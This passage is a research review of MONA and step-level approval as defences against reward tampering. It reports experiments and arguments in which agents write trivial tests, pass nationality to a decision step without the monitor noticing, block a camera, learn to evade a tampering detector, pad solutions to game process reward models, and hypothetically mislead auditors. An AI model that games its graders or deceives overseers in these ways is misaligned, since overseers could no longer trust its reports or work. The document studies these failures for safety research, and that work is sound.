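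Without decoupling, the myopic agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go out of their way to create opportunities. Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopic training may be enough by itself if the best route through a task never passes near an opportunity to tamper. They also warn that one high-level action, such as an instruction to another program, can set off a long sequence of smaller ones, so a single step could contain a whole tampering plan.

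They also penalized an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector suspected tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and it ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, often without setting off the detector.

### Why an agent might tamper without an incentive

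These results concern what training reinforces. To conclude that an agent will not tamper, we must also assume that training produces an agent that pursues only what the objective rewards, and that the agent will behave the same way in new situations. Farquhar and colleagues make neither assumption, and state that "there are no guarantees".

Even if training worked perfectly, an agent could tamper by accident, because the steps that look best to the overseer one at a time might add up to a reward hack. With an M-step horizon, an agent could carry out a hack longer than M steps if the preparations also earned reward within the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give a related example in which an agent that looks two steps ahead earns a total of −91, while one that looks only one step ahead earns 91 by luck. Such chance results prevent them from proving that shorter horizons rule out particular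 kinds of hack. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than deliberate ones, because a long plan that looks good and does harm is hard to find by chance.

A more serious doubt comes largely from the AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. Ngo mainly argues that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. If the overseer approves steps that seem likely to lead to good results, an agent can predict approval by working out where each step would lead. It may therefore learn to make long-term plans, just as an ordinary agent does.

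He supports this with an equivalence. For any approval function A(s, a), there is a reward function that would lead an ordinary agent to rank actions in the same way:

R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ × max A(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and "max" is the highest approval available there. Suppose γ is 1, a step has an approval of 0.6, and the best step after it has an approval of 0.4. The formula gives the first step a reward of 0.2. An ordinary agent adds the 0.4 it expects later and gets 0.6, the step's original approval. Neither form of training is therefore inherently more likely to produce a planner.

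This does not contradict MONA's theorem. Ngo notes that the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence its own training signal. If the agent can inflate the signal at some later point, ordinary training rewards it for steps that lead there, while myopic training rewards it for tampering only once it gets there. The agents in the apple room behaved this way.

However, Ngo doubted that this difference would matter in practice. He thought an agent exploring at random would be very unlikely to find a way to alter its training code if developers took basic precautions. An agent that did alter it would already know what it was doing and want to do it, so developers would need to prevent that intention. Experience with coding agents has weakened this argument. The Qwen Team's model found ways to tamper with evaluation code during training. Many of those attempts passed, so training on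 outcomes would have rewarded them, although test scripts are easier to reach than training code.

Ngo also questioned whether foresight approval prevents later manipulation from influencing the supervisor. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with the whole plot designed to spread pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda, it may sway the supervisor and raise the score. If it is too vague to do that, Ngo argued, it is probably too vague to guide ambitious work such as building a rocket, where the supervisor would have to see months in advance why a particular bolt matters.

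Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but defended it for a different reason. He argued that a small error in an outcome reward can make catastrophic behaviour score highly, whereas a small error in approval rarely will, because the overseer would have to approve of the catastrophic steps. The two disagreed about how overseers decide what to approve. Ngo expected them to predict the outcome and rate it, at least on ambitious tasks, in which case approval would have the same faults as outcome rewards. Shah thought that people mostly judge actions by habits and rules of thumb, and that overseers with enough help could remain more capable than the agents they train. The prediction market supports Ngo's worry about approval based only on predicted results. An overseer who rejects a step because it would mislead customers,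 however much it would improve the figures, is closer to what Shah had in mind.

Neither position addresses the possibility that the agent acquires goals of its own through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training rewards but differs from the intended one in new situations. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes explains how this could happen even if every reward comes from approving a single step. An agent that thinks at length before each step will score better if it plans well, invents new strategies and understands how its auditors think. It will also form expectations about the future, because the auditors care about the future and their beliefs about it are at least partly right. Those expectations will accompany high scores, so the agent may come to value certain future results for their own sake.

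In the complaints example, overseers approve steps that they expect to reduce complaints. An agent could learn to aim for high approval or for a low complaint count, and during training both goals would usually lead to the same choices. Byrnes accepts that training would discourage the agent if it ever gave up immediate approval for a later result. But as long as both goals lead to the same choices, training strengthens the goal of a low complaint count along with the goal of high approval. The choices might differ only when the agent has a new opportunity, such as permission to shut down the complaint form. A sufficiently capable agent could succeed at its first attempt to tamper, before any correction.

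Byrnes bases this argument on his expectation that future systems will learn roughly as a human brain does, and he warns that it may not apply to language models. He also allows that outcome-based training could be worse in this respect. Karnofsky is more optimistic. He thinks misgeneralised goals under process-based supervision are noticeably less likely to cause trouble than directly reinforcing unintended results would be without it. Neither offers experimental evidence, so the size of the risk is still a matter of judgement.

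Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this concern. An agent might reason about its own goals and pick a single step that commits its future selves to pursuing them. MONA doesn't reward this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might also be inclined to do it. In the discussion of their post, a commenter compared the steps of a MONA agent to generations in an economic model, each looking after its own welfare. One generation in such a model may want to limit what the next can do, and a MONA agent with long-term goals could have the same reason to restrict its later actions.

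## What have experiments shown about tampering under step-level approval?

The published experiments test whether an agent that can discover a rewarding way to tamper still learns to do so when later rewards no longer reinforce earlier steps. No experiment has yet tested the broader question of whether a MONA agent would try to bind its future selves.

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which an agent gets more reward by tampering, and trained agents on each task with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. Both methods received the same rewards, including the step-level scores. In the two language-model tasks, they implemented MONA by splitting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes before updating the model, so that the reward for the second step could not reinforce the first. Any difference in behaviour therefore comes from whether later rewards reinforce earlier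 steps, not from better supervision.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In the test-driven development task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests based on the problem statement, each pairing an input with its expected output. It then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on the share of its own tests that the program passed. The task represents work that a developer cannot check directly, so the agent has to supply part of the means of evaluating it. The researchers held back a set of good tests for every problem, which they used to measure the agent's real ability but never to reward it.

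A frozen model, one not updated during training, graded the agent's tests. It was told to give a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. It was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem.

These rewards gave an ordinary agent an incentive to write poor tests. The test score counted only a tenth as much as the program score, so the agent could give up half its test score, losing 0.05 in reward, and still come out ahead if the share of tests passed rose by more than five percentage points. A penalty on long programs strengthened this incentive, because a very short program can pass easy tests. The penalty was 0.002 per character, typically between 0.2 and 1.0 in total.

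After 300 to 400 rounds of training, the two agents had begun to diverge. Both could write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text, but the ordinary agent tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and a blank space. By about 500 rounds, the ordinary agent was typically writing one trivial test and repeating it ten times. For a problem that called for sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returns its input unchanged, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent later settled on programs that always return the same value.

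Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on the held-out tests. Both agents tried tampering strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

It is less obvious why the MONA agent's tests were good. In his interview with Lindner, Filan pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so a grader that scored only correctness would give them full marks. MONA would then remove the agent's incentive to prefer trivial tests without giving it an incentive to avoid them. Lindner replied that the grader probably gave higher scores to broader tests as well, without being told to. Its instructions may have contributed, since they describe the final score as the "overall quality and effectiveness" of the tests. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

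Lindner considers this bias realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten copies of one test odd. The two agents had the same grader, so the bias can't explain why they diverged, but it may well explain why the MONA agent's tests were good. If so, the result depends on an overseer with at least a mild preference for honest work.

The starting point was also artificial, because the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer whose task was to write an incorrect solution. They did this because Google had already trained Gemini so heavily on similar problems that further training would not have improved it. Without the instruction, ordinary training still led to tampering, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. Much of the MONA agent's improvement on the held-out tests therefore probably came from recovering skill the model already had.

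MONA also did not stop the agent from hard-coding answers in the second step. Since this is a single-step hack, Farquhar and colleagues relied on the length penalty to remove the incentive for it. They suspect that the same penalty made the ordinary agent more likely to write trivial tests.

### Loan decisions without nationality

The loan task has a cleaner design, because the researchers knew exactly how well an honest agent could do. They generated applications with an income, expenses, a job and a few other details, and marked each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed 30% of these answers at random. Finally, they made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it 100% of the time.

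The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, was not supposed to use nationality. In the first step it summarised the application, and in the second it accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A frozen model monitored the summary for references to nationality, including indirect ones, and could deduct up to 1 point. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. An agent that relies on cash flow averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so a higher average means it has used nationality.

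Over five runs with each method, the ordinary agent earned a nearly perfect reward, while the MONA agent earned roughly the highest reward possible without using nationality. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 for both agents. The ordinary agent's summaries had passed on nationality without the monitor flagging it. To confirm this, the researchers switched the nationality on each application and changed nothing else, including the correct answer. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

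They also checked whether the hack needed both steps. If the summaries alone were enough, any reader should reach the same decisions from them, so the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen Gemini model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well as the ordinary agent, but later the agent did much better. The agent seems to have first exploited the way the original model would read a summary anyway, then learned a better method that needed both of its steps to work together.

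The loan task is stronger evidence than the coding task for the boldest claim about MONA, that it works even when the overseer does not notice the tampering. The test grader in the coding task probably rated trivial tests poorly, but the loan monitor almost never objected to a summary, so its penalties can hardly have steered the MONA agent away from nationality.

The monitor made little difference in one experiment. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so the agent was rewarded for discussing nationality, but the results were much the same. The ordinary agent still used nationality in its decisions without mentioning it in its summaries. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training began, which matters for whether its written reasoning can be trusted.

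Because of the accident, the loan task compares the training methods on myopic optimisation almost in isolation. The step-level score gave the agent almost no foresight, but the agent didn't need any to write a good summary. Lindner told Filan that each application held perhaps five to ten relevant facts and that the summary had no length limit, so the agent could easily repeat them all. A task whose first step required real planning would have tested the other half of MONA, the overseer's ability to guide an agent towards a distant goal.

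Lindner was also unsure that the result would survive stronger training. MONA still rewards the second step for a correct decision, so the agent gains by learning to detect any trace of nationality that a summary happens to contain. He guessed that this didn't happen because the training was too weak or the model too poor at decoding, and that harder optimisation might bring the hack back. Nationality is binary in this task, so it could slip through by accident far more easily than a complicated message.

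### Blocking the camera

The remaining task is a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. Farquhar and colleagues used it to study longer sequences than they could manage with language models. The board has 16 squares, two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

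The approval in this task came from an ideal overseer. The researchers worked out the best behaviour under the reward they wanted, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. Their approval signal was the expected reward from following that behaviour from each position. They added random noise to imitate worse overseers.

With perfect approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time did not learn to block the camera. As the researchers lengthened its horizon, it blocked the camera more and more often. When the approval was noisy, longer horizons also tended to improve performance, because agents with short horizons often failed to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent did the task well and did not hack.

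Farquhar and colleagues could find the longest horizon that avoided hacking because they knew what the hack was. In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer who doesn't know which hacks are available cannot tell how many steps they take. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a conservative estimate, which in practice means giving up some performance to reduce the risk of hacking.

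They also removed the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. A poor overseer may therefore be worse for safety than none, perhaps because random errors sometimes reward the moves that set up the hack.

These results came from calculating the best moves exactly. The researchers also trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Averaged over ten runs each, ordinary training again led to camera blocking and MONA to the intended behaviour.

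To test whether MONA had succeeded only by keeping agents from ever trying the hack, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in all three runs and took about as long as teaching the task from scratch. Since the agent was already hacking, steering exploration can't explain this result, so the changed incentives must have caused it.

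### When approval comes from playing out the task

The protection vanished when Farquhar and colleagues changed the source of the approval. In a version of the loan task, a frozen model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Although the training was still myopic, the agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, the agent's loan decisions changed too.

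The theory predicts this failure, but the mistake is easy to make. A developer could adopt this kind of approval to reduce the need for human judgement and lose the protection without noticing, because the recorded reward would go up.

### Approval from a learned overseer

Real overseers are less reliable than the ideal one in the gridworld. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer with one that learned from examples. It used two simple classifiers that each took a position and a move as input. One estimated the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it would hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

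| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 steps |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 steps |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 steps |

Only the last row comes from new training. The figures in the other rows come from result files that Google DeepMind released with its code, so although they agree with the original finding, they don't test it independently. Heath did rerun the version that calculates the best moves exactly.

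The absence of hacking under learned approval is weak evidence of safety. In about 88% of cases the agent neither hacked nor completed the intended task, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training it might have become competent, or it might have started to block the camera. Most settings were also run only once. The second classifier needed examples that someone had already identified as hacks, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that the overseer doesn't have to be able to recognise a hack.

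The low success rate is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that learned approval contains too little information to teach the task, or just that training stopped far too early. A run of the original length would help decide between them, and it should not take much compute on a board of 16 squares.

### From small tasks to working agents

The three tasks were designed to be hackable. In their post announcing the work, Farquhar and colleagues call the two language-model tasks "simple but not toy" and say they worked hard to make hacking appear under simple training and to make it easy to see. This is a reasonable way to test a preventive method, because its effect can only be observed on tasks where hacking would otherwise occur.

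A fourth task illustrates the problem. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a price limit in each auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price it paid. Each agent was sure to have the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training, which learned from the whole series, to teach the agents to collude by taking turns to win at a token price. They expected MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to teach them to bid up to their limits. Both methods taught them to do that. The agents under ordinary training tried several ways of colluding, such as opening with a bid of exactly half their limit to reveal it, and earned more when they did, but never settled on one. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Since neither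 method produced collusion, the experiment doesn't show whether MONA prevents it.

The successful tasks show what caused hacking in these settings, but not how common it is in ordinary development, because they were built to produce it. In two quite different language tasks and a gridworld, with the rewards held constant, agents tampered when later rewards reinforced earlier steps but not when that link was cut. The unlearning experiment supports the same explanation by removing the incentive to tamper from an agent that already hacked, and the frozen-model experiment does so by restoring that incentive through the approval.

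There is much less evidence on whether an overseer can guide a long task. The language-model tasks had one preparatory step, and its purpose was obvious. In a task with hundreds of steps, an overseer would have to rate many actions that become useful only much later. Several might look equally good, and MONA would then give the agent no reason to choose the honest one. None of the tasks included an overseer who mistakenly preferred the tampering, which is when MONA is expected to fail.

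Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for really realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. The team started with much more complex coding tasks, but reinforcement learning could not improve the agents of the time because they tried too few sensible strategies. He conceded that nobody trying to build a better coding agent would set up training the way the test-writing task does.

Neither obstacle is as serious now. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), 208 rounds of reinforcement learning raised a coding agent's score on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. Researchers also no longer need to make a special effort to elicit hacking. During the same project, the agent found several ways to obtain the reference source code instead of solving the problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's MiMo models, describes a similar tendency in agents that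 found a published fix and built their own repair from it.

The MiMo team responded by closing loopholes. It cut the agents' working environments off from the outside network, added training examples based on the cheating it had seen, and audited the agents throughout training. It also screened the environments for weaknesses and found many ways to cheat that it had not seen during training and that its existing clean-up procedures did not cover. Such unknown loopholes are the best argument for a method like MONA, which does not depend on finding them, but there seems to be no published test of MONA on agents that do ordinary software work.

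Copied fixes would make a good test of MONA. An agent that looks for a published fix gets no reward until it submits the repair, so ordinary training reinforces the search through that later reward. MONA would reinforce the search only if the overseer approved it. The overseer might well do so, since it is often sensible for a programmer to consult the official source code and the overseer rates the search before seeing what it turns up. The result would depend on how well the overseer understood the purpose of the exercise, which the existing experiments hardly test.

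A realistic test would also have to specify who decides where a step ends. In the MONA experiments, the environment fixed the boundaries. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models learning mathematics exploited the freedom to divide up their own solutions. When rewards depended partly on the share of correct steps, the models broke simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three correct steps out of four scores 75%, and adding 16 trivial correct steps raises this to 95%. Under a different rule, models put the whole solution into a single step to score one out of one. For MONA, merging steps would be more dangerous than splitting them, because the theorem offers no protection within a step.

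## Can the approval of individual steps be gamed?

Under MONA's theorem, an agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, so within that step it has as much reason to impress its overseer as a chatbot has to impress its raters.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes argues that auditing proposed steps trains an AI system to make them look better than they are. He expects the system to start by explaining clearly why it proposes each step, because auditors will prefer proposals they understand. The explanations would then become more elaborate and subtly manipulative, and later include outright disinformation on points the auditors can't check. For example, an agent requesting access to a customer database might at first explain that it needs to look for duplicate records. If auditors give higher scores to reassuring requests, it might learn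 to add that the access is temporary, whether or not that is true. Byrnes considers this kind of manipulation fairly benign, but worries that skill at predicting auditors' reactions might carry over to other kinds.

An agent can also game a step without persuading anyone. In the test-writing task, the MONA agent hard-coded answers within a single submission, so cutting off later rewards did nothing to discourage the hack.

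There seems to be no published case of a MONA agent learning to persuade its overseer. The experiments gave agents little opportunity to learn this, since the frozen models graded lists of tests and summaries of loan applications, not arguments for a course of action.

### Why single-step hacks might be the lesser problem

Farquhar and colleagues defend MONA by arguing that an agent that games only single steps is much less dangerous than one that games whole plans, because single steps are easier to judge and have less impact, and a hacked step is more likely to be useless than dangerous. They compare the actions that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Most research on oversight tries to widen that area, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to leave it. The defence therefore works only if people can evaluate most single steps.

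A single action is easier to judge than a long plan because it gives an agent fewer ways to undermine an evaluation or tamper with a sensor. Early actions in a long plan can also lead to unprecedented situations where nobody knows what to expect. A commenter on the MONA post added that an agent can clearly win a person's undeserved approval more easily for the result of a weeks-long task than for one step of it.

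On some tasks, a single step is harder to judge than the finished result. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, but deciding whether a guess halfway through was wise may take much longer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, argue that on complex problems, verifying the intermediate steps becomes far harder than generating the final answer, and that ordinary annotators struggle to tell a subtle error from a correct but unfamiliar step.

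Many steps can also be judged only in context. Deleting a database table is harmless if the agent made a backup forty steps earlier, but disastrous if the backup failed. Existing tests of step graders hardly cover such cases. According to Zheng and colleagues, the solutions in two common benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. Graders already do worse on ProcessBench as the problems get harder. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the better process reward models, scores 82.4 at finding the first error in solutions to grade-school problems and 66.3 on olympiad-level ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, falls from 93.2 to 82.4. Newer models would presumably do better, but they would also be judging more capable agents.

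Developers can try to limit the impact of each step by choosing its size. This is easiest when they control what the agent's commands can do. The length of a step is a poor guide to its impact, because a single line of code can send a payment or erase a disk. Limiting impact therefore depends on permissions and spending limits as well as on how the work is divided into steps.

An agent that games the approval of individual steps is more likely to be useless than dangerous. Rewarding results over a long period encourages an agent to acquire money, access or influence, since these help with almost any goal. An agent that games one step at a time doesn't need them. Karnofsky similarly argues that a tendency to propose steps that look better than they are is not the kind that leads to losing control of AI. Byrnes tentatively agrees, and thinks this tendency is much less bad than a tendency to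 manipulate auditors into helping the system escape.

This claim concerns only catastrophe, and smaller harms remain. A sorting program with hard-coded answers passes its tests but fails on any new list, so a company might install it and discover the problem when customers' orders go missing. False information also does damage when somebody acts on it. If an agent persuades its overseer that a fraudulent invoice is routine, the overseer will approve the payment.

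### Errors that add up over many steps

An overseer has many chances to make a mistake during a long task. Suppose the overseer misses 5% of bad steps, independently of one another. If an agent proposes 50 bad steps, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. On average, 2.5 get through. Even with a miss rate of 1%, the probability of at least one miss is 39%.

These figures are alarming if a single bad step, such as publishing a password, can do the harm. If a plan needs three particular bad steps, the chance that all three are approved is only 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Breaking work into small steps is supposed to provide this kind of protection. But overseers' mistakes are rarely independent. Someone who doesn't understand network permissions may miss all three steps for the same reason, and the chance could then be as high as 5%.

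Training also responds very differently to an overseer's random and systematic mistakes. Suppose a bad step earns an approval of 1 when the overseer misses it and 0 otherwise. If the overseer misses 5% of bad steps at random, a bad step earns 0.05 on average, so training will favour an honest step that reliably earns 0.9. Now suppose bad steps come in 20 equally common kinds, and the overseer always misses one kind and always catches the rest. The miss rate is still 5%, but steps of the missed kind earn 1 every time, so training will make them more frequent. The miss rate on ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well an overseer will cope with an agent trained against it. The tampering detector in the apple-collecting experiment had the same weakness, since it caught every case until an agent trained against it.

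Some harms result from steps that are each reasonable to approve. An agent that handles a company's suppliers might ask to read invoices, then to correct suppliers' bank details, then to approve small payments without waiting for a manager. Each request saves time and has an innocent use, but together they allow the agent to divert money. MONA does not reward the agent for combining these permissions, so it would do so only by accident or because it had acquired a goal of its own.

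An overseer who reads the agent's whole history might notice that the permissions add up, and Shah assumes in the online discussion of MONA that overseers can see this history. But reading it makes each judgement slower and harder, which weakens the argument that single steps are easy to judge. After several hundred steps, the overseer has to understand nearly as much as someone reviewing the whole project, and has to do so again at the next step.

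### Padding, repetition and empty steps

Most of the evidence on what happens when a model is heavily optimized against a judge of individual steps comes from process reward models for mathematics. These usually score steps for correctness rather than future usefulness, and the experiments mostly use ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore show how learned judges fail, but they don't test MONA.

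In their survey, Zheng and colleagues rate process reward models as easier to game than outcome reward models. As evidence of instability, they cite standard deviations of 71.7 for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. These figures measure variation in text length, in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), in OpenAI's collection of labelled solutions. They don't measure how rewards vary or how a model behaves when it trains against a grader. Uneven step lengths might make padding harder to spot, but they don't show that a grader rewards it. Zheng and colleagues also call outcome reward models robust because they rely on the true answer. Checking answers directly has that advantage, but a learned outcome reward model only estimates whether an answer is right.

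Experiments that trained models against step graders are more informative. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of a set of competition problems. Rewarding correct final answers raised this to 30.6%. When the researchers added scores from a process reward model, accuracy was down to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data, and it fell further in later passes.

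The model had learned to write many steps that contributed nothing. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12, but about eight of them together earned as much as one perfect step, and the solution's total reward reached 146.

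The way the researchers labelled their training data probably contributed to this. They had another model complete each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step after sound working usually doesn't stop the model from reaching that answer, so it counts as correct.

Repetition also occurs without a step grader. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained with a reward that pushed it towards longer reasoning when its accuracy was low. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. A simple penalty on repeated phrases improved its results and shortened its reasoning. Any reward that rises with length can cause this problem, and step grading makes it worse when every extra step earns more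 reward.

### How the step scores are combined

Whether padding raises a solution's overall score depends on how training combines the step scores. Suppose an honest solution has three steps that each score 0.9, while a flawed solution has four steps that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1. The table compares them under four rules for combining scores. The last column shows the flawed solution with 17 easy but irrelevant steps added, each scoring 0.95.

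| Rule | Honest solution | Flawed solution | Flawed solution with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 3.7 | 19.85 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.902 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Summing the scores favours the flawed solution even without padding, because it has more steps. Averaging corrects this, but enough easy steps can dilute a bad one. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of u changes the overall average by (u − r) × m / (k + m), so padding raises the average whenever u is greater than r. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to choose among finished solutions, removes the incentive to pad but penalises honest solutions for their length. Ten steps scored 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, so a model would score higher by combining them into one doubtful step scored 0.5.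 If a solution instead receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, padding can't hide a bad step.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They started from correct solutions to grade-school problems and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the overall score. When they averaged the step scores, adding plausible "verification" steps produced 44 such edits, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the lowest step score instead, they found only one. They also found such edits for a second process reward model from another developer, but the largest increase was 0.005. The method of combining step scores therefore has to be tested together with the model that assigns them.

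*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods rather than edited solutions. The researchers trained a process reward model on OpenAI's human step labels, then used it to train language models in two ways. The usual method credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Their alternative credited each step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gave later steps no credit.

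When the step scores were summed, training collapsed after about 25 updates. The grader gave high scores to steps in which the model thought about how to approach a problem, and low scores to faulty attempts to solve it. The model therefore learned to plan without attempting a solution. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the lowest-score method, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

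The improvement did not last. At around update 270, the model trained on the lowest step score began to give replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all. Its reward rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues explain that the grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score does not depend on whether anything follows. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it gets a high score. Some form of gaming appeared in every run that relied only on the process reward model.

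Each rule thus gives the most reward to a different form of cheating. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the common forms, including reasoning without solving the problem, using very few or very short steps, and meaningless repetition.

Later graders have not solved the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, using only scores from process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to changes of style. A model that small would solve few AIME problems anyway, so the near-perfect scores are more revealing than the low accuracy.

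The two families of grader in these tests encouraged opposite faults. Skywork's grader estimates the chance of success at each step, and the researchers used its score for the last step. With this grader, the model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. With Qwen's grader, the researchers used the lowest step score, and the model learned to avoid errors by writing very little and leaving out substance.

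Qwen's grader had looked more secure in an earlier part of the same study. Tiwari and colleagues searched for text strings that would raise faulty solutions' scores. A 100-token string raised the average score from the smaller Skywork grader from 0.24 to 0.95, while the best string for the larger one raised it only from 0.29 to 0.35. The same kind of search lowered the score from Qwen's grader from 0.66 to 0.44, but a grader that resists inserted text may still reward a model for saying nothing.

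Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current graders detect fluent writing rather than sound reasoning. This seems too strong, since changes in wording had little effect on either grader's scores, and Qwen's grader heavily penalised many false steps. But Qwen's grader usually failed to detect that a solution answered a different question, and kept its scores high even when the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one.

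### Does myopic training prevent padding?

Under MONA, a step's reward doesn't depend on how many steps follow it, so there is no incentive to pile up rewards by adding steps. One of the repairs that Gao and colleagues tried illustrates this, although they designed it for another purpose. Their "Delta" method replaces the last step's score with 0, then subtracts from each earlier score the one that follows it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards become 0.1, 0.8 and 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adds up the rewards from each step onwards, which gives the first two steps their original scores of 0.9 and 0.8.

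The researchers' method was meant to limit the total reward, but it also made the training myopic with respect to the step scores. The reward for a correct final answer still reinforced every step. Accuracy recovered to 30.7%, about the same as with rewards for final answers alone. They also tried a "Clip" method, which subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so bad steps are penalized but good ones aren't rewarded. Using both methods together raised accuracy to 31.4%.

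Myopic training doesn't stop an agent from stalling. Suppose an agent is halfway through a proof and can either restate what it has shown, which is certainly correct and scores 0.98, or attempt the next difficult inference, which scores 0.8 because it might be wrong. If the score measures only correctness, myopic training favours the restatement at this step and again at the next. Foresight approval can avoid this, since an overseer who asks how much each step helps would give the restatement a very low score. A grader trained only to spot errors would therefore make a poor overseer for MONA. However, usefulness is harder for an overseer to judge than correctness.

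### Making the overseer harder to fool

One approach is to help the overseer. In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a commenter proposed a form of debate for judging steps in a chain of thought. A human rater sees the problem, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps. Two AI models each argue for one of the steps until the rater is convinced. A judge model learns to imitate the rater, and its verdicts provide the approval. The rater should also value steps that are easy to follow, so a leap that nobody understands would rank below several small steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap was correct.

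Debate could help especially with long contexts. A debater could point out that an apparently insightful step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, which a person reading alone would probably miss. But the debaters are trained to persuade, so the method works only if misleading arguments are easier to expose than to defend. The commenter thought such assisted judging would probably work for agents below superhuman ability and chains of thought under a million tokens, but cited no experiment.

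If the debaters and the judge are copies of the agent, they may also collude or make the same mistakes as the agent. Zheng and colleagues describe an "echo chamber" in which graders and the models they train have the same blind spots, so training reinforces plausible errors instead of correcting them. They suggest using judges with different designs and training data, and updating the judges whenever the agent finds a new way to fool them.

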